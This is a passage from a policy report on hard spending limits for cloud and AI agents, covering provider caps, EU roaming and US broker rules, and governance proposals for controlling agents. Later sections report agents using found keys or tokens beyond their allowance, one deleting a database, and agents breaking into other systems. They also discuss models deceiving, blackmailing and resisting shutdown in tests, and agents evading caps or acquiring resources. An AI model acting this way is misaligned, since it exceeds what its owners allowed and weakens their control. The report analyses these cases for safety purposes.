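This rules out only the most extreme kind of cap. A provider can block new use and keep the files, as Google does, or keep them for a fixed time, as AWS does for 90 days after it pauses a project. It could also reserve part of the budget for storage. If a customer has a $200 budget and stored files cost $40 a month, the provider can stop all other spending at $160 and keep the files until the end of the month without exceeding $200. The customer would also need a storage quota, or an agent could add enough files to raise the storage cost above $40.

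### Engineering cost

Google once offered hard spending limits on App Engine but later removed them. It stopped customers from creating new limits in December 2019 and later told them it would remove existing ones in July 2021. In an email that a customer posted in *Spending Limits Going Away*, Google explained that the limits hadn't kept up with App Engine's growth and didn't count the cost of newer features or related services such as Cloud Build. Google Cloud now lists the final shutdown as July 2023.

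The email is good evidence that caps take a lot of work to maintain, since each new service has to be connected to them. It also shows that Google could build one. Google chose to replace the limits with other cost tools rather than extend them, and it didn't explain in the email why none of those tools was a cap.

Smaller companies describe similar difficulties. The cloud company Fly.io says in its undated post *Accident Forgiveness* that even useful billing alerts were "incredibly difficult" to build on its old billing system, and that replacing the system was a huge job. Pinecone, which runs databases for AI applications, told a customer in *Monthly spending limit* that it was considering a hard limit but hadn't "heard much request for" one. A company with few engineers tends to build what its customers ask for, but the people who most want a cap may never become customers, so the company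 doesn't hear from them.

Discounts needn't prevent a cap, since Google's caps on some services use list prices. Resellers, which buy cloud services and sell them on, also complicate caps because Google may not know what their customers owe. Google Cloud excludes reseller accounts from its spend caps. Yet when the Japanese reseller G-gen tried a cap on one of its own sub-accounts in late July 2026, the alerts and the block both worked. G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) still advises against relying on this in production, since Google could disable it without notice. One test is weak evidence, but it suggests that the main obstacle to capping reseller accounts isn't technical.

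### Revenue

Many customers suspect that providers leave caps out because they earn money when customers overspend. This is an inference from how providers charge, and it does not appear in any of the public explanations above.

The best evidence that providers' financial interests help explain the missing limits comes from the cases where they built limits early. Azure has long had a hard limit for customers spending free credit, and AI companies cap new accounts that might not pay. In both cases, the provider would bear the loss. This is consistent with companies protecting their own money first, which is a weaker claim than that they want customers to overspend. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) models AI companies as profit maximisers and argues that charging by the token can reward wordy answers, but it doesn't present evidence about why companies leave out caps.

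Amazon's experience with its own AI spending counts against the revenue explanation, because the company had little to gain from its own overspending. One of its teams spent $1.8 million using Claude to match author records to product listings, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. The job ran 860% over budget, and Amazon took five months to notice. That works out to a budget of about $190,000 and average spending of about $12,000 a day, so even a cap that acted a day late would have saved most of the money. By July 2026, Amazon's engineers were building automatic caps for internal projects.

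#### Refunds

Providers also don't collect many of the largest bills. Fly.io claims that "nobody pays those bills", because billing teams spend much of their time forgiving them. It also says that charging for accidents is bad business and that refunds cost it little, because a mistaken job usually runs on computers that would otherwise be idle.

Providers don't always cancel surprise bills in full. AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill but still asked for $1,894. Google cut another customer's bill from £11,550 to £2,887.72, but the customer wrote in *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* that this was still 16 months of their disposable income. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* describes how Google gave zanbezi no reduction on a Gemini bill that came from automated traffic. Support staff classed the traffic as valid use because it came from zanbezi's project. Logan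 Kilpatrick of Google then offered to look into the case, but two weeks after sending him the details, zanbezi was still waiting for an answer.

A refund also leaves the customer dependent on the provider's goodwill. After Google's billing error in August 2025, some developers wanted their money back but received account credit. When one disputed the charges through a bank, Google disabled that developer's payments across its services, including YouTube Premium, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Providers can't simply promise automatic refunds. Fly.io expects cryptocurrency miners would run up bills on purpose and then ask the company to waive them.

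#### Lost customers

A customer of the hosting company Netlify received a bill of about $104,000 after an attack flooded a free site with traffic. Support offered to reduce it to about $5,000. After the story spread, Netlify's chief executive said the customer would pay nothing. He said Netlify's policy was to keep free sites running through traffic spikes that didn't look like attacks, and to forgive bills from legitimate mistakes afterwards. In *Netlify billing horror story*, customers asked whether Netlify would have forgiven a bill that nobody had heard about, and some said they would leave unless it offered a cap. *Add automated kill switch or rate limiting to prevent excess billing* describes being "perfectly happy" for a site to go down after 100 GB of traffic.

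A developer planning to sell software to large companies said in *Set a billing cap* that Fly.io's refunds weren't enough, because such buyers are extremely concerned about unexpected costs. Willison has heard from many people who refuse to use AWS for personal projects because a runaway service might bankrupt them.

Large accidental bills probably reduce a provider's revenue overall. Suppose a customer accidentally runs up a $10,000 bill and the provider settles for $2,500. If the customer then leaves, and would otherwise have spent $100 a month for three years, the provider has lost $3,600 in sales to collect $2,500.

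Small unintended charges could add up to a lot of money across millions of accounts. Somebody who forgets a $40-a-month server, for example, may pay for it for a year without complaining. A low cap would prevent some of that spending. The explanation that providers leave out caps to protect revenue is most plausible for these small charges, though providers don't publish the figures that would test it. Caps can also bring in money. Stripe's *Usage caps* suggests that sellers respond to a customer reaching a limit by offering an upgrade or charging for extra use.

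### Unfinished work

A hard limit can stop an agent halfway through a job, which may waste everything the agent has spent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen call usage limits a "quick but naïve fix" for this reason, and mention users who complain that much of their token allowance goes on incomplete answers. They don't measure how much of the allowance is lost this way.

Suppose an agent has spent $90 of a $100 budget on a report and needs another $20 to finish. A hard limit would stop it at $100, which saves $10 but wastes the $100 already spent. If the agent is stuck in a loop, however, another $20 will buy nothing. The $90 is gone either way, so it is worth continuing only if the chance of finishing, multiplied by the value of the report, is greater than the cost of continuing. A provider that sees only the agent's requests usually can't tell whether it is, and an agent in a loop may well be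 sure that it has nearly finished.

Better planning can reduce the waste. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment that compared two ways of dividing a project's budget among several agents. In the first, an AI model chose the split directly. In the second, the model estimated how much quality each amount of money would buy at each stage, and an ordinary algorithm used those estimates to find the best split. The budgets were 80%, 50% and 30% of what an unrestricted run spent. The algorithm preserved more quality than the model's direct choice, especially with smaller budgets and harder projects.

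This helps an agent make good use of a budget, but it doesn't stop one that ignores its share. A customer could add two thresholds. At 80% of the budget, the software would tell the agent to save its work and finish what it can, and at 100% the platform would refuse further calls. This would greatly reduce the waste, as long as somebody can resume the saved work later.

### What changed in 2026

Google, OpenAI and AWS all introduced or restored hard limits between March and September 2026. Torii (2026), which sells subscription management software, notes that OpenAI had offered them before. Engineering difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for their absence, although OpenAI may have found its old version unreliable.

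McMullin and Gupta say AI has changed how customers spend. A single runaway training job on specialised hardware can use up a budget very quickly, and customers are constantly experimenting. Nambi adds that a five-word prompt can start complex and expensive operations, so the number of requests no longer gives a good estimate of the bill.

AI probably also made it more expensive for providers to forgive accidental charges. Fly.io can refund a mistaken job cheaply because it has spare computers. A provider whose AI chips are all busy gives up paid work when it serves a runaway agent, and one that resells another company's model may owe that company for every token. If refunds did become more expensive, providers had more reason to offer caps. No provider has confirmed this, but it would explain why AI services got the fastest caps. Competition may also have contributed, since customers were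 complaining that Google didn't offer hard limits when other AI companies already did.

The launches most weaken the claim that a useful cap was impossible to build, though engineering effort still helps explain why Google's caps cover only four services. The stored-data argument is also weaker, because Google and AWS both found ways to stop new spending without immediately deleting everything. Revenue looks less convincing as a complete explanation, though providers could still earn from small overruns on uncapped accounts.

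The strongest reason for leaving hard limits out is that they can interrupt a running service, and this concern has shaped the new products that include them. Nambi suggests using Google's caps in test and development environments. AWS designed its limit for experiments, learning and sandboxes (isolated test accounts), and recommends it in production only if a brief pause is acceptable.

### Caps on or off by default

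As of December 2026, AWS and Google Cloud leave their spend caps off until a customer sets one. Firebase prompts customers to create a budget when they upgrade to its paid plan, but that budget only sends alerts.

Willison's default caps, which customers could remove by ticking a box, would most help people who don't know they are at risk or who think an alert protects them. For example, zanbezi had set an €80 budget alert and an anomaly alert, but both arrived hours late, and costs had reached about €28,000 by the time anyone reacted. The bill grew by about €4,150 an hour on average, so a cap that took effect ten minutes late would have let through about €700 over its limit. Kilpatrick said in his reply that he caps his own account at $50.

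A default cap is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it causes:

chance of a runaway × loss prevented > chance of a needless stop × cost of the outage

Suppose a hobbyist has a 1 in 200 chance each year of a runaway bill that a cap would reduce by $10,000. The cap is then worth $50 a year. If the cap also has a 1 in 5 chance each year of taking the site down for a few days, and that would cost the hobbyist $20, its expected cost is only $4 a year, so the cap should be on.

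An online shop might have the same chance of a $50,000 runaway, which makes a cap worth at most $250 a year. If a tight cap has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $100,000 outage, its expected cost is $5,000, so the shop should refuse it. But a cap at ten times normal spending might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that outage, for an expected cost of $100. If it still prevented $40,000 of the runaway, it would be worth $200, which is more than it costs. So for a firm, the size of the default cap matters as much as whether there is one.

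#### Hobbyists and firms

*Please fix the AWS Free Tier before somebody gets hurt* reports that Corey Quinn, the billing consultant, has called for AWS to separate accounts for personal learning from new corporate ones and put hard limits on the learning accounts. That would suit hobbyists and students well. A low default cap with a clear way to raise it would help them nearly as much, and a hobbyist whose project became popular wouldn't have to move to a new account.

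Firms should also start with caps on, at least for new projects and test environments. Agents strengthen the case because they can create projects that nobody knows to cap. The firm would also need an account-wide cap, in case an agent created many capped projects. For live products, the default cap should be well above normal spending, and the provider should let the firm raise it in minutes, since Jonathan's company needed a quick answer more than an unlimited account.

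Willison's box would also have to prevent the agent from changing its own limit, so the provider should ask for a fresh sign-in or another check that the agent can't complete.

#### Safety-critical services

A service that dispatches ambulances should not stop because it has reached a monthly budget. A cap would also give attackers an easy way to shut the service down by flooding it with requests until the budget ran out. For a service like this, the cap should be off unless the operator asks for it, with a person on call to answer alerts and a cheaper backup system ready to take over.

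The exception should cover only the service itself. An agent that tests new software for the ambulance dispatcher can work in a separate account with a hard limit. If that account runs out of money, the test is delayed but the emergency line stays open.

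## Laws that require hard limits in telecoms and finance

Cloud and AI companies decide whether to offer a spend cap and whether to switch it on by default. By contrast, EU law requires mobile operators to stop a customer's data use abroad at a default limit, and US law requires stockbrokers to block orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset amount.

### The €50 roaming cut-off

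When a phone roams on a foreign network, that network charges the customer's home operator, which then charges the customer. Phones download data in the background, so a tourist could run up a large bill without noticing, much as an AI agent's owner can. The EU's first measures against such "bill shock" from data took effect in July 2010, according to BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms regulators.

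The current rules are in Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2022/612, which Lexaris reproduces. The default limit must be close to €50 a month, but no higher, before VAT. It applies to every customer who hasn't chosen another limit, and it works like this:

1. When charges reach 80% of the limit (€40 on a limit of €50), the operator sends a warning to the customer's phone.
2. When further use would exceed the limit, the operator sends a second message, which explains how to continue and what each extra unit will cost.
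3. If the customer doesn't respond as the message asks, the operator must immediately stop providing data and stop charging for it.
4. If a customer on the default limit agrees to continue and then passes €100, the operator sends another message, and again has to stop unless the customer responds.

Operators can instead set the default as an amount of data that costs no more than €50. Customers can opt out of the limit, and the operator must remove or restore it within one working day, free of charge. BEREC found that 92% of operators offered limits in money, 32% offered limits in data, and 83 operators let customers adjust the amount.

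The cut-off passes the refusal test because data stops unless the customer acts. It also avoids the worst of the availability problem, because a customer who reaches the limit loses only data and can still phone for an ambulance.

The law is less effective at stopping an agent from changing its own limit. It requires the customer's explicit consent to go past the limit, but the customer gives that consent by responding to a message. An agent that can read and answer its owner's messages might be able to consent on the owner's behalf.

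The law exempts machine-to-machine devices, such as connected meters, and use outside the EU on networks that don't allow the home operator to monitor its customers in real time. In the second case, the operator only has to text customers on arrival that the guarantee isn't available. A cap needs timely usage data in telecoms, just as it does in cloud computing.

### What happened to unexpected bills

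Since June 2017, operators have generally had to charge domestic prices for roaming within the EU, so the €50 cut-off now matters most outside the EU. BEREC reported an average price of €4.42 per gigabyte for data outside Europe in the third quarter of 2025, so €50 bought about 11 gigabytes. On non-terrestrial networks, which phones may connect to on ships and planes, the average was €149.37 per gigabyte, so €50 bought about a third of a gigabyte.

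Official evaluations are favourable but give little evidence of how many large bills the cut-off prevented. The European Commission's *Outcome of the functioning of Regulation (EC) No 717/2007* (2011) reported that consumers were benefiting from better protection against bill shocks, but did not quantify this benefit. The Commission's *Review of the roaming market* (2025) found few complaints about roaming of any kind. Most national regulators received fewer than 50 in 2023, and even those in the most populous countries received fewer than 300. However, some customers travelling outside the EU still received very high bills.

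Before the current rules, a German consumer came home from a holiday to a roaming bill of €11,000, according to *Extending the EU's roaming rules* (2021) by the consumer group BEUC. In *EU report shows that existing roaming regulation is well-functioning*, the operator Telefónica credits the automatic cut-offs with making bill shock rare. That is plausible, but the Commission's review shows that the average price of data outside Europe also halved between late 2020 and late 2024, which would have shrunk many bills without any cut-off.

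### The market access rule

Trading firms use software that can send thousands of orders a second, and some brokers let customers' software trade on an exchange under the broker's identity. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, to limit the risks of such trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that give customers that access.

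These brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would push the total for a customer, or for the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be designed to block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate other orders.

Suppose a broker gives a customer a threshold of $10 million, and the customer already has $9.8 million in trades and open orders. If the customer's software sends an order for $500,000, the broker has to block it. Open orders count toward the threshold because they may all go through at once. Counting them is like reserving money before each call to an AI model.

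The broker must choose an appropriate threshold, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Customers mostly can't run the controls themselves. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer only if the customer is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. That exception doesn't cover the credit and capital thresholds, so the rule does very well on the self-change test.

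### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, which still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, it kept sending smaller orders without stopping, because Knight had moved the counter it used to detect when an order was complete.

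The server produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades had happened, and the person watching had to remember each account's limit. The tool sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

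The positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. A control that acted one minute late would have let through roughly 70 times the limit, so only a check before each order is of much use at this speed.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then. Its compliance department had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. A legal duty to have a hard limit doesn't help much if nobody tests whether the limit works. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

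### How the two duties differ

| | EU roaming cut-off | US market access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A default of up to €50 a month before VAT | Whatever threshold the broker finds appropriate |
| Default | On, but the customer can opt out | Compulsory for the broker |
| Who controls the limit | The operator enforces it, and the customer can change or remove it | The broker |
| When the check happens | During use, before charges exceed the limit | Before each order reaches the market |
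| Who bears the overshoot | The operator, unless the customer agreed to continue | Usually the broker first, which may try to recover it from the customer |

The laws differ because they protect different people. A tourist can reasonably choose to risk a large data bill because it hurts only the tourist, but a broker's malfunctioning software can hurt people who never dealt with the broker. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices. Letting a customer opt out of the broker's limits would put other people's money at risk.

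Most of the runaway bills described earlier resemble the tourist's, which is a reason for a default cap that customers can remove. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems are more like Knight, so their owners shouldn't be able to waive the protection. But a spending limit would hardly have constrained those break-ins, because they cost so little.

The roaming law also gives the supplier a reason to enforce the limit quickly. Under the terms of Google's caps, a customer like zanbezi would have to pay the roughly €700 that built up during a ten-minute delay. Under a rule like the EU's, Google would have to cover that amount, so it would save money by shortening the delay.

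### Who pays when an agent overspends

Neither law covers purchases made by an agent, but consumer payment law partly does. US law limits what consumers owe for unauthorized payments if they notify their bank properly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual limit at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers.

These maximums may not help someone whose own agent overspends. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the law on electronic transfers presumes a payment is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent then does something the consumer didn't intend. If a woman gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $200, but it spends $900, she would probably owe all $900 on Goodwin's reading. If a thief had copied the card number and spent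 the same amount, she would normally owe at most $500.

A credit card charge is authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the owner's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe the agent could act. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This helps more with unwanted physical goods than with computing time the agent has already used.

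Courts and regulators have yet to settle many of the legal questions about payments by AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US trade group, says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to these payments. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it remains largely undecided who bears a disputed loss under the card networks' agent programs. Her employer, Worldpay, processes payments for sellers, who have a direct interest in the answer. The law firm Freshfields (2026) treats it as an open question whether financial firms' existing compliance frameworks can handle payments by agents.

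Whatever the courts decide, these rules allocate losses after a payment has been made. They don't require a bank to offer a monthly spending limit for an agent, and they may weaken the incentive to build one. A bank that has to refund stolen money will try to prevent theft, but if the law treats an agent's overspending as authorized, the customer bears the loss.

### Duties on cloud and AI providers

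The roaming regulation applies to mobile operators and Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers, so neither requires a cloud or AI company to cap a bill. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button. This isn't a hard limit, because a person has to press the button, and the duty concerns the design of the AI system, not the billing of the servers it rents.

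Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, writes that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK is written for purchases by agents, and that the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first. A vendor's blog is weak support for such a broad claim, but the claim fits the lawyers' account of older payment rules being stretched to cover agents. Chargeflow also reports that in March 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, asked the federal consumer finance regulator to update its rules on electronic transfers. The request did not cover cloud bills.

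None of the laws discussed here requires a hard limit on what an agent spends with a cloud or AI provider, though other laws might. General consumer law might penalise a company that advertised a cap that didn't work, but a company could avoid that by promising only an alert.

OpenAI had no specific duty to keep its spending caps, so when it turned them into alerts, customers could do little except complain. An EU mobile operator that did the same with its default roaming limit would be breaking the law, and the national regulator could order it to stop immediately.

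### Whether the same rules would work for agents

A roaming customer normally has one home operator, which bills for every foreign network the phone uses and can therefore keep a single total. Agents have no equivalent company that totals their spending. If a law required every cloud, AI and payment company to apply a default limit of €50 a month, an agent with accounts at 20 of them could still spend €1,000 a month, or more if it could open new accounts. The law would be useful because it would limit the loss at each company, but the owner would still need to know how many companies the agent could use.

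The market access rule has a similar gap. A broker adds up all the orders a customer places through it, but not those the customer places through other brokers. The rule works as well as it does because an order has to pass through a broker to reach an exchange. Brokers are also licensed, so the SEC knows who they are, can examine their controls and can fine them.

A national law requiring caps could bind the large providers, which probably handle most agents' spending. But a determined agent or a careless owner could rent a server from a small foreign company that has no licence that a regulator could revoke and may not know about the law. A card network could refuse payments to sellers that don't offer a cap, though this would be drastic and wouldn't stop sellers that accept cryptocurrency.

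Cutting off a cloud account can also do more damage than cutting off a tourist's mobile data, since the tourist can find Wi-Fi. A €50 default would be reasonable for a student's first cloud account but far too low for a hospital. Lawmakers could limit the duty to consumers and small businesses, or let providers set the default in proportion to normal spending. Either approach would be harder to enforce than the roaming rule, which is easy to check because it sets a single figure.

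## What AI governance proposals assume about limits

No law discussed so far requires a cloud or AI company to cap an agent, but several researchers have proposed rules that would restrict agents from outside. Many of these proposals assume that somebody can measure what an agent is doing and stop it. Some could rely on existing means, such as closing a customer's account, while others depend on technology that nobody has yet shown to work.

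### A ceiling on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to limit an AI system's "agency", which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently the system sticks to its own preferences), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking a person) and goal persistence (how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail).

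They propose measuring all three inside the model. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates, from a weighted sum of those numbers, how strongly some property is present. One probe would measure goal persistence, for example, and a second would supply a direction, *v*, in which to push the activations:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

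A controller would adjust *α* until the measured score matched a target between −1 and 1. Turning down goal persistence might have helped with the agent that was stuck on a ledger and kept retrying a broken tool.

Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower maximums for riskier uses and prohibit any system above an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores. AI developers would have to apply the ceiling themselves, because doing so requires access to the model's internals.

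No enforceable ceiling of this kind exists. Boddy and Joseph build on an experiment in which probes could read and change a chatbot's internal representation of a user's age, gender, education and social class. They expect the same method to work for agency but acknowledge that it still needs empirical testing.

Even if it works, it would fail the refusal test. A lower score might make an agent less likely to attempt something drastic, but no platform would refuse the request if the agent made it. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware could also leave out the controller.

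### Identifying agents and stopping their actions

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agent. It compares them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer regardless of how well each driver is trained.

Identity binding links an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. The identity could stay private unless, for example, a court asked for it. An agent ID identifies one running agent and can carry certificates about it, such as which tools it may use. A website could refuse agents without one.

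Today an OAuth token can identify the account an agent is using at one service, but it can't link the agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to its parent. The unfinished standards for agent identity address part of this gap.

Certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

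Chan and colleagues also suggest that websites give agents a separate channel from the one people use. Websites would set strict rate limits on the human channel and looser ones on the agent channel, so that agents had a reason to use their own. If harmful instructions began spreading between agents, a website could close the agent channel without shutting people out. In 2025 agents still struggled with pages designed for people, and Chan and colleagues warned that the chance to encourage separate channels might not last. OpenAI's Dots can now sign in to ordinary websites, so agents have less reason to switch.

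#### Ways to intervene

An oversight layer lets a person or a trusted program reject an agent's action, and a rollback reverses an action. Both can help even if few companies adopt them, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other companies recognise it. Railway waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume, which allows a rollback. Chan and colleagues worry that easy rollbacks could make developers and users careless, because somebody else would bear the cost of their mistakes. They suggest charging for rollbacks through insurance premiums or deductibles.

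Investigators may also need to find an agent's owner after it has caused harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using canaries, pieces of text placed where the agent will read them. The AI company that supplies the model can then search its traffic for the canaries and identify the customer. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. For owners who filter or paraphrase the text, the paper proposes canaries that carry the signal in the text's meaning, so removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. The method wouldn't identify someone running a model privately, because no AI company would have the traffic to search.

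*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. Railway's delay, which covers one kind of action at one company, is typical of what exists.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help governments regulate the most capable AI models. Providers would protect the models from theft, keep records of computing use, check what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering.

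Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, since providers do it routinely. A provider can't cut off just one model without looking at the customer's code or data. AWS could therefore have closed the DN42 operator's account, but it would have had trouble stopping the agent while leaving the operator's other programs running.

Providers can also estimate how much computing a large job uses. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one chip would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about four months. An agent running on a few rented servers would fall far short of it, so the threshold can help governments monitor the training of new models but not the everyday activity of agents.

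#### Customer identity checks

The same order would have required US cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained models above the threshold and report them to the Department of Commerce. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers, since an American company could also build a dangerous model.

The order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. In January 2025 President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Providers can still check identities for their own reasons, such as preventing fraud.

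Even while in force, the order gave the government little power to stop anyone. Officials could make a provider block foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but not those whose new models might be misused later. Heim and colleagues concluded that the US would need new legal authority to make providers halt training or deployment that broke safety rules.

### Shutdown duties

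A shutdown duty would require a company to stop an AI system that is causing harm or breaking a rule. Heim and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm. The EU AI Act's stop-button requirement is weaker because it doesn't require cloud providers to stop anything.

Shutting down an agent may require several companies to act. Suppose an agent uses a model from Anthropic, servers from AWS and a virtual card from a bank. If Anthropic stops answering the agent's requests, the agent can't plan anything new with that model. But a script it left on an AWS server may keep sending emails, and subscriptions it bought may keep charging the card. To stop both, AWS and the bank would have to know that the account and the card belonged to the same agent, and they have no shared ID linking the two.

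Someone also has to notice the harm and decide to act. They may do so in time to stop an agent that sends spam for a week, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

The table shows which of the proposed limits existed in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Limit it needs | Who would enforce it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on agency | A maximum score for rigidity, independence and persistence | AI developers, supervised by a regulator | No, and the measurement is unproven |
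| Agent identity | Refusal of agents that nobody answers for | Websites, platforms and payment companies | Within single services, but not across them |
| Oversight and rollback | Power to reject or reverse an action | The user's software and the service that carries out the action | For some actions |
| Cloud oversight | A maximum amount of computing without approval | Cloud providers, on a government's behalf | Providers have quotas, but no US duty ties them to approval |
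| Customer identity checks | Refusal of computing to customers who fail the check | Cloud providers | Only providers' own checks in the US, since the 2023 order is defunct |
| Shutdown duty | Power to stop one agent everywhere it operates | AI, cloud and payment companies together | Each company can close its own accounts |

### An argument with four premises

The proposals that rely on outside companies share a line of reasoning, which is easier to test when written out:

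1. An agent needs resources, such as money, computing power or access to systems, to do serious harm.
2. It gets those resources through a small number of providers.
3. The providers can measure what it uses and refuse to supply more.
4. An agent that they refuse can't get the resources elsewhere.

If all four were true, limits at a few companies would be enough to prevent serious harm. But Heim and colleagues say only that their scheme suits risks from large-scale training and deployment, and that governments would need other measures as well.

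#### Does serious harm need resources?

Training one of the most capable models can cost tens of millions of dollars, so the first premise holds well there. It holds poorly for cheap but damaging actions, such as the break-ins in the hacking spree, which cost about $50 each.

The premise still holds if access counts as a resource. The PocketOS agent could delete the database only because it had found a token that allowed it to. But the second premise then becomes much harder to defend, because access comes from every company that issues a password or key, many of them small, rather than from a few large providers.

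#### Do the resources come through a few providers?

The second premise is strongest for very large amounts of computing. Heim and colleagues point out that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If regulators set a threshold just above what today's models use, a developer secretly training the next generation would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Few providers have that much capacity, and coordinating the work would be slow and expensive.

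Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on private hardware, with no cloud or AI company involved. Chan and colleagues say that no intermediary can monitor agents run this way. However, the agent still has to act on other people's systems, so a bank can decline a payment it attempts and a hosting company can delay a deletion it requests. This is a good reason to put some limits at the services agents act on, as well as at the companies that run them.

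Some AI developers own their data centres, so the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues warn that such a company has little reason to report itself. They suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protection.

#### Can providers measure and refuse?

Providers can measure computing and spending, though often late, but they have more trouble telling who is responsible. If a thief uses a stolen key, the provider measures the use correctly but attributes it to the victim, who passed the identity check honestly. A limit on the account is more reliable because it applies to whoever has the key. A spend cap that took effect quickly would have limited the loss from the stolen Gemini key even if Google never found out who had it.

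An agent can get around a per-account limit by opening many accounts. With 1,000 accounts capped at $100 each, it can spend $100,000. Chan and colleagues cite the case of a man who used many fake accounts to defraud the music service Spotify of millions of dollars. Identity checks make this harder, but Heim and colleagues note that websites already offer convincing AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents.

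Identity checks deter attackers less when each new account has a higher limit. If a fake identity costs $20 and gives the attacker an account with a $100 cap, evading the limit adds 20% to the attacker's costs. With a $5,000 cap, it adds 0.4%. Identity checks therefore work best on platforms that give new accounts low limits and raise them slowly.

#### Can an agent go elsewhere?

An agent or its owner can often respond to a refusal by going elsewhere. Heim and colleagues worry that customers would move to countries with weaker rules, so they want an international agreement like the one against money laundering. One option they discuss is to sell advanced chips only to countries that join. This depends on the US and its allies keeping their lead in making those chips, and it wouldn't affect chips that people already own. People can also get around a refusal by buying stolen credentials on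 the underground market.

The fourth premise is more plausible for an agent that isn't trying to evade anyone. If AWS had refused the DN42 agent a second server, the agent might well have made do with one. But relying on this would be unwise, because the PocketOS agent didn't appear to be trying to evade anyone either, and it still went looking for another token when it ran into a credential problem.

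The argument is therefore fairly convincing for huge training projects. Limits also give some protection against careless agents, but only weak protection against cheap attacks by people who have planned ahead.

### Agents that acquire resources

Some researchers worry that agents will acquire resources for themselves. Almost any goal is easier with more money, computing power and access, so an agent might seek them even if nobody asked it to. An agent with enough of them could keep running after its owner tried to stop it.

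Boddy and Joseph list resisting human control and self-copying among the harms a misaligned agent might cause. They cite tests in which models deceived people, used blackmail and resisted attempts to shut them down. These tests show what models can do in situations researchers set up, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

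An agent can start acquiring resources without planning to take over anything. When one Codex session used up its subscription allowance, it found a key and continued at its owner's expense. The simplest explanation is that it was trying to finish the job.

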